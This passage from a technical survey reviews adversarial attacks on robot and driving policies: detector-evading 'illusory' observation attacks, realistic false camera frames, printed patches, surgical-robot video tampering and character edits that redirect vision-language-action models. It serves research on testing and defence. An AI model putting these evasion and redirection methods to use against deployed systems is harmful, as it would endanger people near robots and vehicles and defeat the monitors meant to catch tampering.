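The simplest repair keeps the norm limit and adds a second limit on how fast the error may change. If $p_t$ is the error at step $t$, the adversary must satisfy

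$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert \le \delta .$$

Researchers call perturbations temporally coupled when they can change by at most $\delta$ from one time step to the next. If $\delta$ is 0.1 degrees and each step lasts 20 milliseconds, a false tilt reading needs at least 60 steps, or 1.2 seconds, to swing from 3 degrees left to 3 degrees right.

Checking the limit takes one subtraction per step. The search becomes a little harder because the adversary's best choice now depends on its previous error as well as the true state, so the tester has to include that error in the adversary's state.

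How much the limit weakens an attack depends on the policy. In the earlier one-number loop with $k = 2$, an error that kept changing sign displaced the state by $20\epsilon$. If the error may change by at most $\epsilon/10$ between steps, the largest possible displacement is $2\epsilon$. For the gentle policy, the worst error was constant, which the limit still allows. The limit suits faults that build up slowly, such as a drifting sensor or dirt on a lens. It is the wrong choice for electronic noise, which jumps from one reading to the next, because a tight $\delta$ would exclude most of it.

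In 2024, Liang and colleagues developed temporally coupled versions of learned adversaries, including PA-AD. Sun and colleagues compared the original and coupled versions of PA-AD in the Atari game Freeway, against a well-defended policy and with a budget of 15/255. The policy scored 29.0 under the original and 28.5 under the coupled version. The coupling constraint did not weaken the attack here, but neither version lowered the score much.

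Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, let the limit on the change grow with the errors themselves:

$$\delta_t = \delta_{t-1} + \alpha \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1 .$$

The growing limit $\delta_t$ on the difference between errors is meant to model attacks that intensify over time. But two errors within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so the limit no longer rules anything out once it reaches $2\epsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and errors at the full budget, this happens within 20 steps.

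The experiments used simulated balls and cars that earn reward for moving fast or in a circle and incur a cost for breaking safety rules. In one of the four tasks, Ball-Run, the coupled attack raised an undefended policy's cost from 5 to 242, while an uncoupled attack designed only to maximize cost raised it to 11. In the other three tasks, the coupled attack caused no more cost than the uncoupled one. The coupled attack was also designed to lower the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coupling.

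Xu and colleagues also trained a policy to resist coupled attacks, and its cost under their attack stayed below 4 in all four tasks. In Car-Run, its reward rose from 760 without the attack to 900 with it, while its cost hardly changed. The attack was not the worst case for this policy, because leaving the observations unchanged would have resulted in a lower reward.

### Pictures that could be true

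Neither of these limits depends on what a picture shows. Sun and colleagues instead define realism by comparing a false observation with the states that can actually occur:

- A state is valid if some policy could reach it from a normal start.
- A false observation is realistic if its straight-line distance from the nearest valid state is at most $\delta_1$.
- It changes the meaning of the scene if that nearest valid state is not the true state.
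- It is history-aligned if the nearest valid state could come next, with a probability above zero, given the last few observations that the policy received.
- A sequence of observations is trajectory-faithful if its total distance from the true states over the last few steps is at most $\delta_2$.

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. An image of the same road without the pedestrian is close to the true scene, and it is realistic because crosswalks are often empty. But it does not fit the earlier frames, since people don't vanish from one frame to the next. The adversary could instead show a continuous imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. Each frame then follows from the one before, but the sequence moves further from the true scene over time.

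Sun and colleagues built both attacks, SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I. Both use a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise in stages, which is trained on ordinary rollouts to generate the next frame from the recent history. SHIFT-O gives the model the true history, while SHIFT-I gives it the history the policy has seen. Each attack then steers the generated frame towards one that makes the policy choose actions of low value in the true state.

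These definitions are hard to check directly because nobody can list the valid states of a driving simulator, so Sun and colleagues use substitutes. For realism, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on normal frames, then measure how badly it rebuilds a false one. For history alignment, they measure how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one false frame into the next. This measures smoothness, so a frozen picture would get a perfect score. For faithfulness, they use standard measures of how similar the false frame is to the true one. Every new environment also needs its own diffusion model.

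The table shows results for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The policy had a defence called DP-DQN, which uses its own diffusion model to reconstruct the true frame from the recent history. An undefended policy scores 34 without an attack. A similarity of 1 means identical to the true frame.

| Attack | Score | Steps with a changed action | Autoencoder error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
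| Projected gradient descent, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3% | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10% | 6.1 | 0.59 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 27% | 6.4 | 0.82 |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22% | 9.3 | 0.60 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 23% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51% | 1.1 | 0.99 |

Rotation changed slightly more of the policy's actions than SHIFT-O did but lowered its score less, presumably because SHIFT-O targeted harmful actions. The defence worked against pixel noise because it could remove the noise, but it was much less effective against a false frame that looked like a normal one. A test that used only norm-bounded attacks would have made DP-DQN look almost invulnerable. In the driving simulator, an undefended policy's return fell from 40 to 10 under SHIFT-O and to 6 under SHIFT-I.

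The autoencoder errors are low partly because Sun and colleagues designed the attack to adjust each frame to reduce them. SHIFT's transitions between frames were no smoother than those of gradient attacks with a small budget. The adversary also had access to the policy, its defences and the true state at every step.

Sun and colleagues say existing attacks face a "trilemma" because each achieves at most two of three properties: changing the meaning, fitting the history, and staying faithful to the true trajectory. They present this as an observation about current methods and leave finding an attack that does better on all three as an open problem. Their definitions allow such an attack. For example, if chance decides whether a distant pedestrian steps off the kerb, both outcomes fit the history, and the two images differ by a few pixels.

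A perturbed image can also look realistic without being an error that a real camera would make. An empty crosswalk is an ordinary sight, but no camera fault erases one pedestrian and leaves the road behind them intact. SHIFT therefore models an attacker who controls the camera feed, and its results have little bearing on a car that faces only glare and dirt. The policy is not clearly at fault for the resulting failure either, because the image no longer shows the pedestrian it should have braked for.

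### Trajectories that pass for normal

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, apply the limit to whole trajectories. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over everything the policy observes and does in a rollout without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under the adversary $\nu$. The adversary must keep the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them small:

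$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho}\left[\log \frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right] \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, and $\epsilon$ limits the divergence instead of the size of an error. The quantity in brackets measures how strongly a trajectory indicates no attack rather than an attack, and the divergence is the average of this quantity over normal trajectories. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no monitor that uses only the policy's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

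Their smallest example has one step and two starting states. The first occurs with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The policy observes the state and picks one of two actions, one of which is right for each state. The returns in the example imply a reward of 2 for the right action in the first state and 1/2 in the second, if a wrong action earns nothing. Without an attack, the expected return is

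$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 .$$

An adversary with no limit always reports the wrong state, and the return falls to 0. But the policy now observes the first state two thirds of the time instead of one third. The divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1/3}{2/3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2/3}{1/3} = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2 \approx 0.23 .$$

In this symmetric case, evidence of the attack builds up at the same average rate. A monitor given both distributions would typically reach odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of an attack after 20 rollouts, but would have hardly any evidence after one.

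If the divergence must be zero, the adversary has to preserve the frequencies. It always reports the first state as the second, and reports the second as the first half the time. The policy then observes the first state with probability $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, as it should. It acts correctly only when the second state occurs and the adversary reports it truthfully, so the expected return is

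$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{6} .$$

The adversary therefore does a sixth less damage if it keeps the statistics normal. A norm limit, by contrast, would rule out both attacks if the two states were far apart and allow both if they were close together.

The divergence is hard to estimate for larger problems because it involves every possible sequence of states behind the false observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead penalize the adversary for observations that differ from what the normal dynamics would produce after the previous observation and action. This requires access to the simulator's dynamics. Training their adversary took 10 to 20 hours per task, compared with 6 to 12 for an SA-RL adversary.

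The table compares SA-RL and illusory adversaries in four simulated control tasks. Both had to stay within the same $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2 on normalized observations. Each policy had an anomaly detector trained on normal trajectories and set to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes.

| Task | Return, no attack | Return, SA-RL | Detected | Return, illusory | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
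| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 4% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 2% |

The illusory attacks did less damage in every task but still ruined the policy's performance, and the detector flagged them about as often as normal episodes, or less often. These detection rates partly reflect the design, since Franzmeyer and colleagues set the limit in each task to match this detector's sensitivity. The high rates for SA-RL are more informative because they show that a standard detector flags almost every trajectory produced by an adversary limited only by a norm.

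People noticed the difference too. Ten university students watched a video of a normal pendulum or cart, then judged whether other short clips showed the same system. They marked 81% of the SA-RL clips as different, but only 32% of the illusory ones. They also marked 34% of the normal clips as different, so the study is weaker evidence that illusory clips look normal. With ten people and so many false alarms, it could easily have missed a real gap of ten percentage points between illusory and normal clips.

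In the strictest version of the attack, with a divergence of zero, the policy receives observations from a simulated system that obeys the normal dynamics but started from a different position. The policy balances the simulated pole while the real one falls. A tester learns little about the policy from this failure, because any policy that performs well under normal conditions would also try to balance the simulated pole. The remedy has to come from outside the policy, and Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend both protecting the hardware that carries the observations and building better detectors.

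### Searching for the most likely failure

All the limits so far divide perturbations into allowed and forbidden. Adaptive stress testing allows any disturbance that a probability model of the environment could produce, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the objective as

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E .$$

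Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, such as a gust of wind or another driver's swerve, $p$ is its probability density in state $s_t$, $T$ is the final step, and $E$ is the set of failures. An adversary trained with reinforcement learning can do the search. It receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at every step, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed, or otherwise a penalty that depends on how close the system came to failure.

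In a common special case, this turns out to be a norm after all. Suppose the disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The logarithm of the product is then

$$\text{constant} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t x_t^2 ,$$

so for rollouts of a given length, the most likely failure is the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm over the whole rollout. If a robot falls either after one tilt error of $3\sigma$ or after three errors of $1.5\sigma$, the squares add up to $9\sigma^2$ and $6.75\sigma^2$, and the three smaller errors are about three times as likely. What adaptive stress testing adds is a reason for choosing that norm, provided that the probability model is right. Measured sensor errors could supply $\sigma$, much as they supplied the 3-degree limit for the walking robot.

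Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for disturbances that led to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search had no access to the prototypes' internal state. It controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, and returned to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. The simulator could therefore have generated every disturbance it found in an ordinary run.

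The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Lee and colleagues gave plain random sampling the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, and it found none. These figures are not estimates of risk. In nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

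In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb started its climb from below the other. In some cases with three aircraft, conflicting messages between them led the system to give all three the same instruction, so they came closer together without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

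In some other failures, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider these even rarer than their model implied, because the model left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. A failure may therefore rank as likely only because the model is incomplete. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) acknowledge in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene, and that the search can get stuck on a failure that is not the most likely one.

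Koren and colleagues also argue that the probability of the most likely failure bounds the probability of any other failure, since no other failure is more likely. This bound applies to each failure separately, not to their total probability, so a system with one fairly likely path to failure may be safer than a system with a million slightly less likely ones.

### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

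A pedestrian can walk into the side of a stopped car with fairly ordinary movements, so a search for likely collisions will find many cases like this. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tested a rule-based driving program with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk, and counted any approach within half a metre as a failure. In all 25 failures that the standard method returned, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

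The first remedy rewards the search for finding failures that differ from earlier ones, measured by the distance between their paths. With this reward, a car came too close to a pedestrian in 4 of the 25 failures, and one car came too close to the other in 6. The pedestrian still caused the remaining 15, so rewarding variety alone does not remove unavoidable crashes.

Their other remedy counts a collision only if the car was at fault. They judged fault using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines a safe distance and the proper response when the distance becomes unsafe. The search earned its full reward only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the time. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the standard method mostly found collisions that were not the car's fault. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision,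 and in most of them for more than a quarter of the steps. In one collision, sensor noise made the car drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping.

This remedy requires rules for deciding fault, and those rules need values for reaction times and braking. The choice of values affects which failures the search finds. A car can also follow every rule and still hit someone whom a more cautious driver would have missed, so a collision can be avoidable even when the car is not at fault.

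Lee and colleagues had a more direct way to find avoidable failures. They ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side with the same random seeds, and rewarded the search algorithm for finding near-collisions that happened to only one of them. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. Since TCAS avoided a near-collision in those 28, ACAS X probably could have too, although the two simulations could draw different disturbances once the flight paths diverged. The comparison needs a second system that can avoid the failure, as the reference policy does in reward-preserving attacks. It will miss any failure that both systems share, even one that a better system would avoid.

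## What have these tests found in robots, in simulation and on hardware?

Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran the most thorough test on a physical robot, and the 3-degree tilt error in the earlier examples comes from their work. More recent tests are mostly of robot arms that follow written instructions. Developers usually train these arms to copy human demonstrations, so the tests also show whether adversarial testing works outside reinforcement learning.

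### Limits from field experience

Shi and colleagues tested two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first is a small network that uses only readings of the robot's own joints and body. They trained it with open-source code and used it for controlled comparisons in simulation. The second, from Miki and colleagues, also has a memory and receives 208 readings of ground height. It seldom fails in the field, and Team CERBERUS used it in winning the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest.

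Against the competition policy, the adversary could act through three channels:

- It could command any forward or sideways speed up to 0.5 metres per second, and any turning rate up to 0.5 radians per second.
- It could falsify the estimated roll, pitch and yaw by up to 3 degrees each.
- It could push on the feet with up to 15 newtons, to imitate stumbling and slipping.

The policy cannot sense the forces directly. Shi and colleagues did not perturb the joint angles because modern joint sensors have negligible errors. They also let each perturbation change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 20-millisecond step, so the error in the tilt reading took at least 0.4 seconds to go from 3 degrees left to 3 degrees right.

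These limits are judgements about what robots meet in the field. The 3-degree limit on orientation error may be too low for outdoor use, since these errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground. It may also be too harsh a test, because 3 degrees was the peak error on a flat floor and the adversary is allowed to hold its error at that peak indefinitely.

The adversary is a neural network trained with PPO. Without further restraint, such adversaries learn to jump between the extremes of their range, which real orientation errors don't do. Shi and colleagues therefore added a smoothness penalty, the last term of the objective:

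$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_\infty .$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ is 1 until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point at every step and does best by causing a fall quickly. The extra reward $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ is for tilting the body, shaking it, and driving the motors beyond their torque limits, giving the adversary a signal of progress before it has caused its first fall. In the penalty, $\theta_i$ is the weights of the adversary's $i$-th layer. The product of the layers' norms is an upper limit on how sharply the network's output can change as its input changes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

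### Random pushes and human volunteers

The learned adversary for the blind policy pushed on the simulated robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis while the robot walked forward on flat ground. Shi and colleagues compared it with four standard tests within the same limits: a constant push of random strength and direction, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions at the same rate, and shoves lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time.

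The maximum force was the same in all the tests, so the adversary's advantage came from timing and direction. The 1,000 trials are also limited evidence of robustness to random pushes, because a policy that fell in 0.3% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 without a fall.

People also found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push it with up to 100 newtons and override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds under their attacks. An adversary without joint readings, limited to five changes a second, needed 1.38 seconds. The adversary had the advantage of a full training run to practise in. But engineers often look for weaknesses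 by hand, and five minutes of such testing would have missed this one 97 times out of 100.

### Combined channels and the right objective

In simulation, adversaries that controlled only the commands, only the orientation error or only the forces failed to topple the robot running the competition policy, but adversaries that controlled any two of these succeeded. A 3-degree tilt error, for example, brought the robot down only when combined with a badly timed command or shove. Testing each type of perturbation separately would therefore have missed these failures.

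The usual attack objective, the negative of the policy's reward, also failed. An adversary trained with it, as in SA-RL and similar methods, did not learn to make the robot fall. A walking reward contains many penalties, such as those for missing the commanded speed or straining the motors. A robot that keeps walking badly goes on collecting these penalties, whereas a fall ends the episode with a reward of 0. The adversary therefore gained more by keeping the robot upright and walking badly. The adversary also failed to cause falls when it was no longer penalized for each step without a failure. It still succeeded without parts of the extra reward, but training took 650 or 720 iterations instead of 240. Liu and colleagues found the same mismatch between low reward and danger in policies with safety limits.

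On the physical robot, Shi and colleagues used only the command and orientation channels, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. As in simulation, the attack failed with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees and succeeded with errors of up to 3 degrees. They stopped the robot just before it hit the floor to protect the hardware.

The match is good evidence that the simulator places the threshold correctly for these two channels on flat ground. The hardware trial didn't include forces or rough terrain, which probably makes the robot easier to topple. In simulation, an adversary that could sense the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase, then made it fall there. The trial also didn't measure how often commands and sensor errors would combine this badly by chance. Shi and colleagues call the risk "non-negligible", but the policy's good record in the field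 suggests that it is small.

Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. In simulation, an adversary with the same command and orientation limits toppled another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, which was run by a model predictive controller. This type of controller plans movements using an explicit physical model and involves no learning.

### Randomized training and retraining

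Shi and colleagues also tested whether domain randomization is enough to make a policy robust. They trained a policy under random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, then trained an adversary with the same maximum force against it. The adversary still made the robot fall, using forces within the range the policy had trained on. The policy did withstand larger forces than one trained without random pushes, and further training against the adversary let it withstand larger forces still.

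They repeated the competition policy's training with the learned adversary replacing random disturbances 5% of the time. They kept the share low because an adversary that topples robots so easily can teach a policy to be overcautious. A new adversary could not topple a robot running the retrained policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The retrained policy also worked on the physical robot while an operator gave it extra pushes. On a wet whiteboard and on a mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original policy but recovered with the retrained one. Across four kinds of terrain, retraining changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 metres per second.

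An experiment with the blind policy suggests caution in interpreting a retrained policy's survival of a second attack. Shi and colleagues first allowed the adversary to push the robot from one side only, and retrained the policy against those pushes. A new adversary that could push from either side then toppled the robot from the other side. Each training run of the adversary tends to settle on one way of causing a fall, so a second attack may fail only because the search settled on a strategy that no longer works.

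### Policies that learn by imitation

Most vision-language-action models, the kind that the *ReasonBreak* tests attacked, learn from recorded demonstrations, so they have no return for an adversary to lower. Testers count completed tasks instead. The rest of the method still applies, because an attack needs only the trained policy and a closed loop to run it in. Attackers usually push the model's predicted actions away from those it would otherwise take, much as the maximal action difference attack does.

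Many of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. It has four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

Attacks on the camera image are limited to either a small change to every pixel or any change within a small region, usually called a patch. These limits describe different threats, because an attacker has to tamper with the video signal to add faint noise to every frame, but anyone can print a patch and leave it on a table. A policy's result when each pixel can change by up to 8/255 therefore doesn't predict its result against a patch that covers 3% of the image.

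### Faint noise over the whole image

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) reports that projected gradient descent with a pixel budget of 16/255 cuts the LIBERO success of OpenVLA, a widely used open model, from 95% to under 5%. This is the most striking figure for pixel-limited attacks, but also one of the least reliable. Tai credits it to a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which other researchers describe as a study of patches. The 95% baseline is also doubtful, because Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, measured OpenVLA's success without an attack at between 53% and 78%, depending on the group of tasks.

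Tai's own attacks on recorded frames changed OpenVLA's predicted action, a list of seven numbers, by an average distance of 0.72 with a budget of 2/255 and 0.92 with a budget of 16/255. Most of the effect therefore appeared at the smallest budget. But errors on recorded frames poorly predict what happens in a closed loop, as Ye and colleagues found when they redirected robot arms.

Tai also offers a theorem as proof that a model must trade capability against robustness, but the theorem doesn't imply any trade-off. Tai measures both as amounts of shared information and shows that their sum cannot exceed a fixed budget. However, the proof bounds each quantity separately, and in one of Tai's examples a policy reaches both maximums at once.

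### A surgical robot on a lab bench

Much firmer evidence comes from hardware. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 620 trials on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The robot had two tasks: picking a piece of foam off soft artificial flesh and dropping it into a container, and pushing a needle through an artificial wound. They trained three kinds of policy by imitation: ACT, Diffusion Policy and the vision-language-action model π0. They assumed that the surgery is done remotely over a network, and that an attacker has the policy's weights and can alter the video.

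The tests compared random noise with three attacks. One adds the same precomputed noise to every frame, and another computes new noise for each frame by projected gradient descent. The third drops the limit on pixel changes and uses a trained network to alter each frame in ways that resemble a change of brightness, contrast or tone. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials when the aim was only to disrupt the task.

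| | Foam, ACT | Foam, Diffusion | Foam, π0 | Needle, ACT | Needle, Diffusion | Needle, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Same noise every frame | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| New noise every frame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting-like changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jin and colleagues also tried to steer one of the robot's joints in a chosen direction. Across both aims, the average task success rate fell from 72% without an attack to 11%. Noise under a pixel limit usually ruined the task but mostly failed to steer the joint. It changed the joint's movement by about 1% or less, sometimes in the wrong direction. The lighting-like changes steered the joint somewhat better.

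The strongest pixel-limited attack, which computes new noise for every frame, is also the least practical. Each frame took about a tenth of a second against ACT, more than three seconds against π0 and about five against Diffusion Policy. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the foam task and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They noticed this attack after 1.8 seconds on average, because the video slowed down. They noticed the precomputed noise after 6.3 seconds, when the tool had strayed 12 millimetres, and the lighting-like changes after 5.2 seconds, when it had strayed 43 millimetres, which would be a serious error in surgery.

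Jin and colleagues tried two defences, using ACT on the foam task. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, raised successes from 6 to 8 under the precomputed noise and from 0 to 3 under the new noise, but did not help against the lighting-like changes. Training on attacked images did about as much harm as an attack, cutting successes from 9 to 3 when there was no attack.

The trials used artificial tissue and a single mounted camera that viewed the scene from outside, whereas a surgeon works through an endoscope. The robot's joint readings were always correct. The attacker had extensive access, although the lighting-like changes computed for ACT also disrupted π0.

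Fan and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small self-driving car, which left its track under directed errors but not under random ones. They trained the car's policy with reinforcement learning, so the gap appears under both kinds of training. However, both studies added the perturbation digitally, so neither tested whether it would still work when printed and seen through a lens in changing light.

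### Printed patches and a textured ball

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a patch using only the first few dozen frames of a task, then left it unchanged. They placed it where the model's attention to the instruction was strongest. They adjusted its pattern to move the model's attention to words such as "bowl" away from the object and to turn the arm sharply off its path.

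Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, optimized the surface pattern of a ball with a 3-centimetre radius without using the model's weights. Their attack tries a small random change to the whole pattern and the opposite change, runs the robot with each version, and moves the pattern towards whichever does more harm. Repeating this in simulation took about a week on one graphics processor.

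The table shows the success rates on physical robots.

| Attack | Model and task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch, 18 cm square | OpenVLA, put a bottle in a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Printed patch, 18 cm square | OpenVLA, move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |
| Textured ball | π0, average of five tasks | 60% | 28% |
| Textured ball | RDT, average of five tasks | 43% | 18% |

With 50 trials per condition, the drops in the patch results are far too large to be due to chance. The simulated results for the same attack are harder to interpret, because Wang, Han and colleagues count every failed task as a success for the attack, including tasks the model would have failed anyway. OpenVLA failed 87% of the Long tasks with a patch designed from 30 frames, but it failed 47% of them without a patch in tests by Wang, Li and Xu.

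The physical patch trials used a rigid stand to keep the patch facing a fixed overhead camera, so they did not test patches seen at an angle or cameras that move. They also did not compare the patch with an ordinary printed picture, so some of the drop in performance may come from having an unfamiliar object in view. In simulation, Wang, Li and Xu found that a patch of random noise did much less harm than an optimized one, so the pattern matters there.

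Yang and colleagues tested a robot with three cameras, two of which move with its wrists. In simulation, success fell by 16 to 21 percentage points when only the wrist cameras could see the ball, by 12 to 15 points when only the overhead camera could, and by 31 to 40 points when all three could. A ball with a radius of 5 centimetres lowered success less than the smaller ball did, because it often extended beyond the edge of the picture.

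Yang and colleagues report no trial with a plain ball, so the ball's mere presence may explain some of the drop in success. These models are easily distracted. Clutter, new materials and changed lighting alone cut π0's simulated success from about 75% to 35%, and adding the patterned ball then cut it to 2%. There is indirect evidence that the pattern matters. When Yang and colleagues optimized the pattern only to make the arm's movements jerky, the ball lowered success by 8 to 12 percentage points. A plain ball would probably lower it by no more than that, so most of the drop in simulation comes from the full pattern. Nobody has made this comparison on the physical robot.

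JPEG compression hardly affects patches, because they don't depend on the faint detail that compression removes. In Wang, Han and colleagues' simulations, the average failure rate was 81% without a defence, 79% with compression and 80% with blurring.

### Comparing the picture with the joints

Wang, Li and Xu noticed that adversarial patches which work across many tasks tend to disturb how the model represents the robot itself. Some hide the arm, and others produce internal features like those of a second arm at the patch's location. They based their defence on the fact that a patch can change the camera image but not the arm's actual position.

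The defence uses the joint readings, the robot's dimensions and the camera's position to compute where the arm should appear in the image. It then looks for the arm in the model's visual features, using typical features of robot and background collected from clean images. If the arm-like features lie too far from the expected position, it raises an alarm. To repair the input, it finds the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch and stops the model from attending to them, a few at a time, until the mismatch is small enough.

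On LIBERO, seven kinds of patch reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 10%. The defence raised it to between 42% and 75%, compared with 53% to 78% without any attack, and hardly changed performance when there was no attack. Without the defence, two of the three patch attacks that Wang, Li and Xu tried on π0 did little damage on some groups of tasks, but the third cut its success rate to between 8% and 40%. The defence restored it to between 82% and 97%.

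OpenVLA's success rate also fell to between 1% and 7% when the image contained a second, ordinary-looking robot arm, even though nobody had optimized the arm's appearance. Detectors that look for strange textures mostly missed this arm, but the comparison with the joints detected it.

On a physical arm, OpenVLA put a yellow duck in a blue bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, in 5 of 20 with a patch, and in 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The experiment covered one task and one kind of patch.

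Wang, Li and Xu also tested attackers who know about the defence. When the optimizer had to keep the mismatch low, the patch became less harmful, until it did about as little damage as random noise. They tried this with one type of attack on one group of tasks, so a better search might still find a patch that is both harmful and hard to detect. A more basic gap, which they acknowledge, is that the defence doesn't cover patches that change how the model sees the objects but leave its view of the arm intact. The evaluation did not include Wang, Han and colleagues' patch, which works partly by moving attention away from objects. The defence also needs a calibrated camera and trustworthy joint readings. On a walking robot, the false tilt reading is an error in the robot's measurement of its own body, which this defence uses as its reference.

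### A few wrong letters in the instruction

The written instruction is another input that an adversary can alter. The model receives it again each time it chooses new actions, so one typo affects the whole rollout. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) searched for small edits that make a robot carry out a different task. In their example, the instruction "put the bowl on the staove" makes the robot put the bowl on a plate.

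The budget here is measured in characters. The edited text must also be readable, still look like the original command, and not mention the attacker's task. A person would still know what to do, so if the robot does something else, the model has failed. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also kept only scenes in which the model could do both the original task and the attacker's task when given plain instructions. Like Ye and colleagues' image attack, their search runs the robot with each promising edit and compares its actions with those the same model would take if given the attacker's instruction.

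The search succeeded in more than 90% of scenes for seven of nine models on LIBERO. The lowest rate was 83%, for VLA-0, and the highest was 97.5%, for π0.5. A typical successful edit changed three or four characters. These percentages count the scenes in which a search that could rerun the same scene many times found at least one edit that worked, so they don't measure the danger of ordinary typing errors. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also redirected a physical SO-100 arm, a small six-jointed robot, after training several models further on data from the arm.

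An attacker that learns a reusable strategy produced lower figures. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to edit a robot's instructions, rewarding it when the robot failed, took longer or broke safety constraints. The language model is a learned adversary like SA-RL's, with text edits as its perturbation set. Across six models that normally complete more than 90% of LIBERO tasks, the attack reduced success by 20.6%, lengthened action sequences by 55% and increased constraint violations by 33%. But some edits insert whole clauses, such as extra constraints or a request to check each step, so a robot that then takes longer may just be following its instructions.

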